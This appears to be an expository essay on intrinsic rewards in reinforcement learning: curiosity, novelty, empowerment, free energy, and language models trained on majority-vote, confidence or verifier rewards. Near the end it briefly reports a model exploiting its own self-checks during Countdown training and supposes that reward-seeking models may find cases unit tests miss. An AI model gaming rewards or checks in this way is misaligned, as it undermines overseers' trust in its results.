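An agent can avoid the trap if its reward depends on learning instead of surprise. Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the world:

$$r_t = D_{KL}\left(p(\theta \mid h_t, s_t)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid h_t)\right)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how different one set of probabilities is from another. With the doubtful coin, a tail raises the agent's belief that the coin is fair from ½ to 1, which is worth one bit. A head lowers it to ⅓, which is worth 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, further tosses are worth nothing. Orseau and colleagues' ideal knowledge-seeking agent works on the same principle, but no real agent can list every way a complex world might work and update the probability of each.

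One practical substitute is to train several world models on different samples of the agent's experience and reward the agent for finding situations where their forecasts disagree. If five models forecast 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an untried switch, the variance of their forecasts is 0.08. After enough tosses of a fair coin, they all forecast about 0.5, so the variance is close to zero. But models that all make the same mistake also agree, so the agent gets no reward for checking their forecast.

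Learning progress rewards improvement directly. The agent compares how well its model predicts an observation after learning from it with how well it did before:

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(s_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(s_t)}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}(s_t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(s_t)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the observation before and after the update. If the model starts by forecasting 0.9 for heads, the squared error for a fair coin begins at 0.41. As the error falls towards 0.25, the agent makes progress and keeps watching. When the forecast settles at 0.5, progress falls to zero and the agent leaves.

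This works only if the forecast settles. A model that moves from 0.5 to 0.55 after each head will always look slightly better on the toss it has just seen, so the agent will keep earning a small reward from noise. Rewarding learning progress can also make an agent give up too soon. Someone who can't yet read makes no progress with a physics textbook, even though they could learn from it once they can read.

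Updating a large model and testing it again after every step also takes a lot of computation. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore asked whether a sequence model that learns from its context, without changing its parameters, could calculate a curiosity reward with less. They proved that no rule using a finite number of such a model's predictions gives the exact information gain in every world where results depend on both chance and the current state. In simpler settings, where each result depends only on the action and the unknown facts, one of their rewards approaches the information gain over long runs. This reward compares how well the model predicts the rest of the run with and without a given observation. In controlled experiments, this approach trained agents to explore optimally.

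### Novelty

Another way to avoid noise is to reward new places instead of failed forecasts. The oldest version counts visits. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, the reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The first visit to a state earns a reward of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works on a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so almost every state looks new.

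Random network distillation gets round this with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and turns each image into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent has seen. The reward is its error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(x_t; \theta) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat f$ is the learner. The error is small for familiar kinds of image and large for unfamiliar ones. Chance plays no part in the answer, because $f$ always gives the same numbers for the same image. A coin lying heads up therefore stops being rewarding once the agent has seen it often enough, even though it can't predict the next toss. A television that kept showing new kinds of picture could still hold the agent's attention.

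Burda and colleagues combined this reward with the game score in several games where rewards are rare. The average final scores were:

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Game score and prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| Game score and random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

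Novelty helped a lot in these three games, but in another, Pitfall!, none of the agents scored above zero. Agents that received no game score also did well at Montezuma's Revenge, consistently finding more than half of the rooms. One found 21 of the 24 on the first level. In the best set-up, four out of five runs reached a top score of 6,700, but the agents didn't score that highly every time, because once picking up a key had become familiar, they had no incentive to keep doing it.

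Once the agents that also received the game score had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often started putting themselves in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Agents rarely survive dangerous situations for long, so these situations stay unfamiliar. The agents also failed to plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, an agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward. The agents did this only rarely and by luck.

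Novelty can guide evolution as well as learning. In a method called novelty search, each simulated robot gets a score for how far its behaviour is from that of its nearest neighbours among current and past robots:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour. Experiments in 2011 compared this with an ordinary search that favoured robots finishing close to the goal of a maze. In a hard maze with dead ends near the goal, the ordinary search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and random selection in 4, but novelty search succeeded in 39. The dead ends trapped the ordinary search, because a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. In an easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search was about three times faster.

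These results depended on how the researchers described the robot's behaviour. They used its final position, which suits a task where the goal is a place. When they used only its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could wander off in endless new directions without learning anything about the maze. The ordinary search succeeded in 2 of 100. So an objective can make a search worse, but novelty search needs a description of behaviour that ignores most trivial differences, and in these experiments a person supplied that description.

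### Curiosity in worlds that people designed

Burda and colleagues ran the first large test of curiosity alone, in 54 environments including 48 Atari games. They rewarded agents only for prediction error and used the game scores only to measure how well the agents played. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because that signal would have revealed much of the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score highly when its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive.

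The curious agents scored higher than random agents in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from the network that identified actions, and in 70% when they used random features. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, a simple tennis game, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the emulator.

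Beating a random player is a weak test, and the results probably depend heavily on game design. In Breakout, the bricks form increasingly complicated patterns as the ball knocks them out. When the agent loses all its lives, it returns to the original wall, which it has seen many times. A curious agent therefore tries to keep the ball in play, and collects points as a side effect. Mario similarly finds new scenery by surviving and moving forward. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers guide players through a game by arranging its challenges as a kind of curriculum, so seeking novelty often raises the score.

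The match isn't perfect, and curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. No designer has put something interesting behind every difficulty in a kitchen or a chemistry laboratory, so we should expect curiosity to match human purposes less well there. But the experiment shows that agents can learn complicated behaviour without any external reward, if they need that behaviour to find something new in their surroundings.

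### Control and skills

Curiosity and novelty reward what an agent finds out or where it goes, while empowerment rewards its control over what happens next. Belikov's formula takes the largest possible information $I$ between an action $A$ and the next state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The first term on the right is high when many different things could happen next. The second subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the agent knows its own action. Suppose a remote control has four buttons, and each selects one of four channels at random. The next channel has an entropy of two bits, but knowing which button was pressed doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 and random static can't trap the agent.

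A working TV remote can keep an agent that seeks empowerment on the sofa. If each of four buttons reliably selects its own channel, empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, as much as in the middle of an open grid, so the agent has no reason to leave. Belikov warns more generally that an agent may stay in a small area with many reachable states. Looking further ahead can help, because two moves on the open grid can lead to nine different squares, while two presses of the remote still lead to only four channels.

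In practice, a network can estimate control by guessing which action the agent took from the states before and after. The reward is then

$$r_t = \log q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the action actually taken. An agent that chooses equally among four moves earns two bits when the network is certain which one it made. If it walks into a wall in the corner of the grid, the network can't tell which of the two walls it hit, and the reward is one bit.

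A related method tries to build up a set of different skills. Keller and colleagues used a version that works like this:

1. The agent draws a random number $z$ from 1 to 50 and keeps it for a whole episode.
2. Its policy receives this number along with each observation, so it can behave differently for each value.
3. A classifier looks at the resulting states and guesses the number.
4. The agent earns a reward of $r_t = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z)$, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the right number and $p(z)$ is 1/50.

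The agent receives about 5.6 bits of reward for a skill that the classifier always identifies correctly, and none for a skill it identifies only by chance. Over time, the agent should learn 50 distinct behaviours, but standing on 50 different floor tiles would earn as much reward as running, jumping and 48 other complex skills. Once the classifier identifies every skill with certainty, the agent gets no further reward for making its skills harder or more useful.

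### Free energy and the dark room

Curious agents look for surprise, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things avoid it. A squirrel can survive in only a few of the conditions it might be in, so staying alive means rarely leaving them. Surprise here means improbability according to the animal's own model, which includes what its body and evolution have prepared it for. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula for free energy as

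$$F = D_{KL}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\right] - \ln p(o)$$

where $o$ is what the senses register, $s$ is its hidden cause, $p$ is the animal's model and $q$ is what it currently believes about the cause. The first term measures how far this belief is from the best one the model allows. It can't be negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise, $-\ln p(o)$. An animal that mistakes a hose for a snake can reduce free energy by correcting its belief. It can also act, so that its senses register something more expected.

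The obvious objection to minimizing surprise as a goal is that an animal could do it best by sitting in a dark, silent room. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what the animal expects as well as on how varied its sensations are. If a squirrel's model gives starving a probability of 0.01, then starving in the dark room has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, however steady the darkness is, so the squirrel will leave as soon as it can. Some animals do live in caves, but they have evolved bodies and brains that fit the dark.

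Thornton, the theorist, thinks this answer leaves the principle empty. If we can credit an animal with whatever expectations fit its behaviour, it minimises surprise by definition. If we credit it with none, the principle again implies that it should seek out a dark room. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. Clark, the philosopher, adds that the principle is compatible with so many ways of life that it may explain little about any particular mind. These criticisms seem fair, since the reply avoids the dark-room problem by building the squirrel's needs into its expectations.

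Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, show where the needs enter the mathematics. They score a policy by how closely the outcomes it leads to match those the agent expects to reach:

$$Q(\pi) = -D_{KL}\left[P(s_T \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(s_T \mid m)\right] = H\left[P(s_T \mid \pi)\right] + \sum_{s_T} P(s_T \mid \pi)\, \ln P(s_T \mid m)$$

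The entropy term $H$ favours variety. The other term acts as a utility, favouring outcomes $s_T$ to which the model $m$ gives a high probability. An agent that maximises the sum of the two explores when it has no strong preference. If it expects to spend half its days at a lake and half in a forest, always going to the lake scores 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, while dividing its time equally scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If it expects to be at the lake 99% of the time, always going there scores −0.01 and dividing its time equally scores −1.61.

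This is not quite curiosity, because an agent that chose between the lake and the forest by coin toss would score as well as one that alternated deliberately, and neither would need to learn anything. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term will also seek knowledge, and so leave the dark room. That makes sense if learning now prevents errors later.

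In Schwartenbeck and colleagues' scheme, the expectations that act as goals are set in advance and don't change with what the agent observes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly finds that, without preferences, minimising free energy only makes an agent's beliefs fit its world. A free-energy agent therefore needs something like the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of hunger. Evolution can supply these to a squirrel, but a robot's engineer would have to choose them or find a process that does.

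### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Most studies of intrinsic reward test a few methods, each with its own learning algorithm, which makes the methods hard to compare. Keller and colleagues put 24 rewards into the same agent, DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains on the results that model predicts for its actions. Nine of the rewards were for curiosity, based on measures such as prediction error, disagreement and learning progress. Four were for reaching rarely visited states, and eleven were for control or distinguishable skills.

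Each agent had four parts, which learned from different things:

1. An exploring policy learned only from the intrinsic reward and collected experience.
2. The world model learned to predict this experience. Task rewards didn't influence it.
3. A separate part of the agent learned from the task rewards that the explorer happened to come across, so that it could predict which situations earned them.
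4. A second policy practised in the world model to earn as much of this predicted task reward as possible. The researchers then tested this policy.

Keller and colleagues call the test "zero-shot" because the agent had never collected experience specifically for the task. But task reward still trained the part of the agent that performed the task. Without that reward, an agent with a perfect model of a pair of legs would not know whether to stand, walk or run. The experiment measures how well an agent learns about its world from intrinsic rewards, but it does not test whether those rewards can determine what the agent should do.

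After a million steps of exploration, many of the methods matched agents trained on the task from the start across 25 body-control tasks, where the agents sensed the positions of their own joints. The results were much weaker in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, which the agents saw as images. After five million steps of exploration, the best combination of intrinsic reward and world model reached 51% of the score of agents trained on the game. Many of the rewards for rare states, control or skills did no better there than random exploration.

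Several things could explain the gap. Making a stone pickaxe requires a long sequence of discoveries, and Keller and colleagues think the world model's memory was too weak to connect them. They don't think images alone were responsible, because some agents that used images did well at walking. The explorers also had no goal of making a pickaxe, which may have contributed. The experiment can't separate the effects of the weak memory and the missing goal.

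Curiosity rewards did best overall, and simple ones often beat elaborate ones. Across nine tests of how well agents adapted to a task, rewarding plain prediction error improved results by 17.7% of the task-trained score on average, compared with 12.8% and 0.8% for two versions that learned special features. Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life, was an exception. It improved results by 23.8%, compared with 20.1% for random network distillation alone.

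To test adaptation, the researchers kept each agent's world model and stored experience, replaced the parts that had learned the task, and then trained the agent directly on the task. After 500,000 steps of Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. But the other agent had already spent five million steps exploring, so for a single task, training on it from the start would have taken fewer steps in total. Exploring out of curiosity saves experience only if the same world model is used for several tasks.

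In a simulated kitchen, exploration prepared agents for some later tasks but not others. Of the six tasks they tried, agents using random network distillation opened the microwave every time, but no method could open the hinged cabinet, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. In Craftax, agents that practised longest inside a fixed world model became much worse at adapting to the real game, perhaps because they had committed themselves to the parts of the game that the model already covered.

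### Deciding what matters

Intrinsic rewards give equal credit for facts that carry equal information, whether or not they are useful. An agent that seeks information has as much reason to memorise the positions of pebbles on a beach as to learn which berries are poisonous. Suppose a world contains a million equally learnable facts, 100 of which are relevant to some task. An agent that learns 1,000 facts without regard to the task will learn 0.1 relevant facts on average. Real facts are less independent than this, so an agent that discovers a law of physics learns something useful about almost everything. This is probably why curiosity works so well for learning to move a body, where the same dynamics affect every task, and less well for learning to craft a particular tool.

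Cédric Colas and co-authors propose agents that set their own goals. Such an agent imagines a result, tries to bring it about, and rewards itself if it succeeds. Keller and colleagues mention an earlier system of this kind, LEXA, in which one policy explores and another learns to reach goals that the system imagines. Practising goals has an advantage over collecting facts, because an agent that has practised reaching thousands of goals can often reach one that somebody else gives it. That ability is most of what Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires.

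But the agent also needs a rule for choosing its goals. If it earns a reward whenever it succeeds, the easiest plan is to choose goals it has already achieved. A designer can prevent this by making it prefer goals that are new, or those at which it is improving fastest, but these are the same novelty and learning-progress rewards applied to choosing goals. This shows that an agent can pursue goals nobody assigned it, although a designer still wrote the rule for choosing them. It is weaker evidence that the goals will be important, since an agent could spend all its time getting better at stacking stones.

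Rubén Moreno-Bote and co-authors go further, proposing that an agent could seek only to keep many future options open. This might produce sensible behaviour without a separate reward for each need. A robot that runs out of power has no options left, so it would look for a charger before then, without needing a reward for a full battery. Learning to walk or open doors would also give it more options later.

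Many achievements require giving up options, which is a problem for an agent rewarded for keeping options open. Someone who practises the violin for ten years gives up many other things they could have done in that time, and may gain fewer new possibilities than they lost. The agent also needs a way to count possible futures. If it counts every arrangement of furniture as a different future, it will get more reward for being in a room full of chairs than for earning a medical degree.

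## Language models that reward their own answers

An agent that learns from curiosity still gets unexpected observations from its environment. A language model can train on maths problems without such feedback. It writes several answers to a problem, a program computes a score from those answers alone, and the model trains on the score. This would be useful to developers because the usual method needs a correct answer for every training problem, which people may be unable to supply once models work on problems that no person can solve. If training on these scores could keep improving a model, the model would need no external reward signal after its first training on text.

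### Confidence and agreement

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position $t$, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and we can call this set of probabilities $p_t$. Confidence rewards are high when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Two common ones are self-certainty and negative entropy:

$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\left(U\,\|\,p_t\right), \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

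$T$ is the length of the answer, $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $H$ is entropy. If the vocabulary has only two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −0.69. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the rewards rise to 0.51 and −0.33, whether or not the more likely token is correct. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) shows that such rewards can all be computed by scoring the model's confidence at each token, averaging the scores, and transforming the average if necessary.

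Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same problem. The best known is majority vote, and training with it works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to each problem in a batch, for example eight.
2. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each response and finds the most common one, $\hat a$.
3. Each response earns a reward of $r_i = 1$ if $a_i = \hat a$, and 0 otherwise.
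4. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem, and often divides by the spread of the rewards.
5. A policy-gradient update makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The model then moves on to the next batch.

Suppose five of eight responses give 408 as the answer to 17 × 24, two give 398 and one gives 418. The average reward is 0.625, so each response with 408 gets +0.375 and each of the others gets −0.625.

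Both kinds of reward depend on what the model can already do. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards carry useful information only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right. A model that makes the same mistake in most of its attempts fails the second condition.

### How the leading answer takes over

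He and colleagues worked out what majority vote does to a single problem. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for changing the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Responses with the leading answer have a reward of 1 and all others have 0. If the leading answer has probability $p$ before the round and $p^*$ after it, then

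$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by about 2.72:

| Round | Odds of the leading answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% |
| 3 | 13.4 | 93% |

The figures are the same if the leading answer is wrong, so a correct answer that starts at 35% falls to about 4% after three rounds.

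The multiplication repeats only because each round's penalty applies to changes since the start of that round. If the penalty always applied to changes from the original model, the leading answer would reach 64% and stay there. The difference can be negligible when β is small. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a β of 0.005 in its experiments with confidence rewards, and for majority vote that value would allow the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

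He and colleagues present a theorem that the probability of the leading answer converges to 1. As first stated, it assumes that the same answer wins the vote in every round and that its probability rises in every round. These assumptions are not enough, because the probability could go from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, rising forever without passing 0.5. The detailed proof relies on a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed share of the distance from $p$ to $p^*$. The counterexample violates this assumption because the share keeps shrinking, from about 20% to 10% to 5%.

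But convergence doesn't require training to reach $p^*$ in each round. If every update goes halfway to $p^*$, an answer with 40% probability rises to 52%, 64% and then 73%, and still approaches certainty. Full optimisation is needed only for the theorem's exact rate, at which the remaining doubt eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round.

The stronger assumption seems realistic for single problems. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 responses per vote. The winning answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. With only eight responses per vote, the winner of a close vote could easily change from one round to the next.

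### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once using majority votes as the reward and once using true answers. At first, training with majority votes worked as well as training with true answers on three sets of competition problems, and sometimes better. Later in the majority-vote run, the model's answers increasingly matched each other while its accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five self-scored rewards, then combined the choices that had kept training stable. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

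The rewards failed in three ways. Accuracy declined gradually with majority vote and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Rewards for low average entropy led the model to pad its responses with repeated text, which is easy to predict and so lowers the average.

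Researchers trained a language model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward, to test whether training corrects errors or only strengthens what the model already prefers. The model's top answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident. But training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and training on any one of them led the model to solve two problems it had not practised.

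Training on small datasets of 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on 32 problems improved the model's results on competition problems even when almost all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues think that with so few problems, the model learns a few isolated answers, right or wrong, without changing its general behaviour much. They recommend self-scored reward for test-time training, in which a model practises on the problems it has to solve. On a set of 40 competition problems, this raised accuracy without collapse.

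Zhang and colleagues found an even shorter period of improvement. They used confidence rewards to train three base models, which have learned to predict text but not been tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as those about answer format, and only a little came from better reasoning. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little and often got worse.

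Zhang et al. attribute the gains in base models to their high initial entropy, which leaves them room to become more decisive. As entropy falls further, the models write fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders a step. He et al. object that base models collapse sooner than tuned ones despite having higher entropy. The two findings are compatible because Zhang et al. measured how much a model improves, while He et al. measured how long it trains before collapsing. High entropy may help a model improve quickly without preventing a later collapse.

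*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) independently tested majority vote and self-certainty on several models and subjects. In long runs, majority vote failed on every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in maths. Self-certainty failed on all of them, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which collapsed after about 200 steps.

Gains by Qwen models are also weak evidence that a reward is informative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which even spurious rewards improved some models' mathematical reasoning, apparently by bringing out abilities from their earlier training.

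### When wrong votes cancel out

The theorem treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this changes what majority vote can achieve. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they calculated the parameter updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem came from that problem's own label, and nearly all of it came from the other problems in the batch.

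A wrong vote therefore does much harm only if other wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority was wrong on 76. If 76 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about $\sqrt{76} \approx 8.7$ times as large as one error, but if they all point the same way, it is 76 times as large. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors were about as unrelated as those from a random reward, while the updates from true answers shared a direction. The majority-vote update was likely to improve the model on 82% of the 76 mislabeled problems.

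They tested this explanation by corrupting true labels, either by reversing labels at random or by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the estimated cosine between the corrupted update and the true one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

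| Labels reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

On 66 difficult test problems, the model's majority answer was wrong before training. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as would change by chance if the model were just sampled again. Learning from correct answers on some problems seems to have improved the model's answers on others, which seriously challenges the idea that majority vote can only strengthen the answers a model already favors.

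These runs are much weaker evidence against eventual collapse, because they lasted about 20 steps, compared with 1,000 in the longest run by He and colleagues, and all used one Qwen model. Training on true answers also still worked better. On a set of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training. Wilson and colleagues add that errors from successive steps were slightly correlated, so they built up a little faster than independent errors would.

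Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how errors with a common direction could cause the collapse, and why it depends on the number of problems. Imagine $N$ yes-or-no problems. The log-odds of "yes" on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem and $v$ affects them all, like a general preference for short answers. Each $u_i$ gets only a $1/N$ share of the training, while $v$ gets a push from every problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and a small accidental bias in $v$ has longer to grow. If it grows enough, the model gives the same answer to everything. This becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

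$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\left(F^*/F\right)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the model's initial confidence in its preferred answers, $F$ is the average push from a vote among three samples, and $F^* = 0.096$ is the largest value $F$ can take. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p = 0.6225$, $F$ is about 0.0576 and the formula gives roughly 510 problems. Ding's simulations gave 536. If the model starts out more than 79% confident on every problem, the theory predicts no collapse at all.

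Ding also trained small networks to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Networks never collapsed when they were built so that no parameter could push all the answers the same way, but many collapsed once Ding added such a parameter back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory was less accurate for individual networks. Its best predictions were right 71% of the time and mostly underestimated the risk of collapse. One confident network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although the theory predicted almost no risk.

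Researchers have tried many remedies. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* combines majority vote with a reward for novel reasoning. In *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) give more weight to responses the model wrote with steady confidence, and reduce the reward when the most confident response disagrees with the vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that excluding problems with overly divided votes delayed collapse in one set of tests. Ding's own remedy, a bonus for giving varied answers across problems, stopped the networks from giving the same answer every time, but their accuracy still fell to chance and their answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Adding some true labels helped substantially in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), but part of the reward then comes from outside.

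### Solving and checking

A verifier avoids the problem of self-confirmation because its result doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of the answer. It is useful when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Four numbers give 7,680 expressions to try, from 24 orders, 64 choices of arithmetic operations and 5 ways to place the brackets. Checking a proposed expression takes three calculations. The difference is much larger for proofs. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten possible moves at each one, a search might have to try $10^{20}$ sequences, while a proof checker only has to check 20 steps.

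A compiler or proof checker applies the same rules however strong the model is, so its results stay reliable as the model improves. But majority vote becomes less informative as the model grows more confident. Once all eight responses to a problem agree, each gets a reward of 1, and subtracting the average leaves 0 for all of them. The model then learns nothing more from that problem, even if the answer is wrong.

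Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and this can help even if the model does its own checking. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown by rewarding them when they judged that their own expressions reached the target. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. At around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. A model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class this reward as external, although the model computes it. The arithmetic constrains the judgement, but nothing outside the model corrects its arithmetic mistakes.

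Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it. We can run a program on a thousand inputs in seconds, but proving that it works on every possible input may be harder than writing it. Unit tests are reliable only for the cases they cover, and a more capable model may be better at finding the cases they miss, especially if its training has made it reward-seeking.

### Systems that set their own problems

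With a verifier, a model can also invent its own exercises. In Absolute Zero (2025), one language model both sets and solves puzzles about short programs. According to *SPADE* (2026), the system started from a single example, a function that returns whatever input it receives. To solve a puzzle, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer checks the answers by running the code, so nobody has to write an answer key. For example, if a program returns $x^2 + x$ and the output is 56, either 7 or −8 is accepted as the input.

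The model earns a reward for solving puzzles, and also for setting difficult ones:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - \bar r_{\text{solve}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{solve}}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75 for setting it, and one that it always solves earns nothing. A rule like this needs an exception for impossible puzzles, which would otherwise earn the most. Another system that *SPADE* describes, Self-Questioning Language Models, rewards problems that the model neither always solves nor always fails, but it judges success by majority vote. It can therefore choose problems of a suitable difficulty and still learn wrong answers to them.

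Absolute Zero needs no human-written problems or solutions for this training, but its model had already learned from human text. Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the human text too. Two networks start with random parameters. One writes programs, a simple universal computer runs them, and the other learns to predict their output. With more computing power, the second network steadily improved at predicting several kinds of natural data, although neither network had trained on any. This is a proof of concept, and better prediction of natural data is still far from general intelligence.

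AlphaProof relies more on problems written by people. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal problems in all. Lean checked every proof. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variants and trained on them, a method that *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* calls test-time reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

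Its successors soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Another system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also written formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved long-standing open problems autonomously, with a computer checking every proof.

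These results show that systems with a verifier can go beyond what people already know. They are weaker evidence about self-set problems, because most of these provers also use human problems, human text and elaborate search methods, and the results don't show how much each contributes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a more direct way to use self-set problems. When one model, the Solver, fails to prove a statement, a second model writes a related but simpler one for it to practise on, and Lean checks the attempts. The original statements give the second model a target, but people chose them.

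### Is a proof checker an external objective?

A verifier such as a proof checker applies rules that people fixed before training, so the model can't earn more reward by becoming more confident. In this sense, the verifier provides an external criterion for each answer, even if it runs on the same computer as the model and the reward never comes from outside the system. Its verdict provides information that the model's own assessment doesn't.

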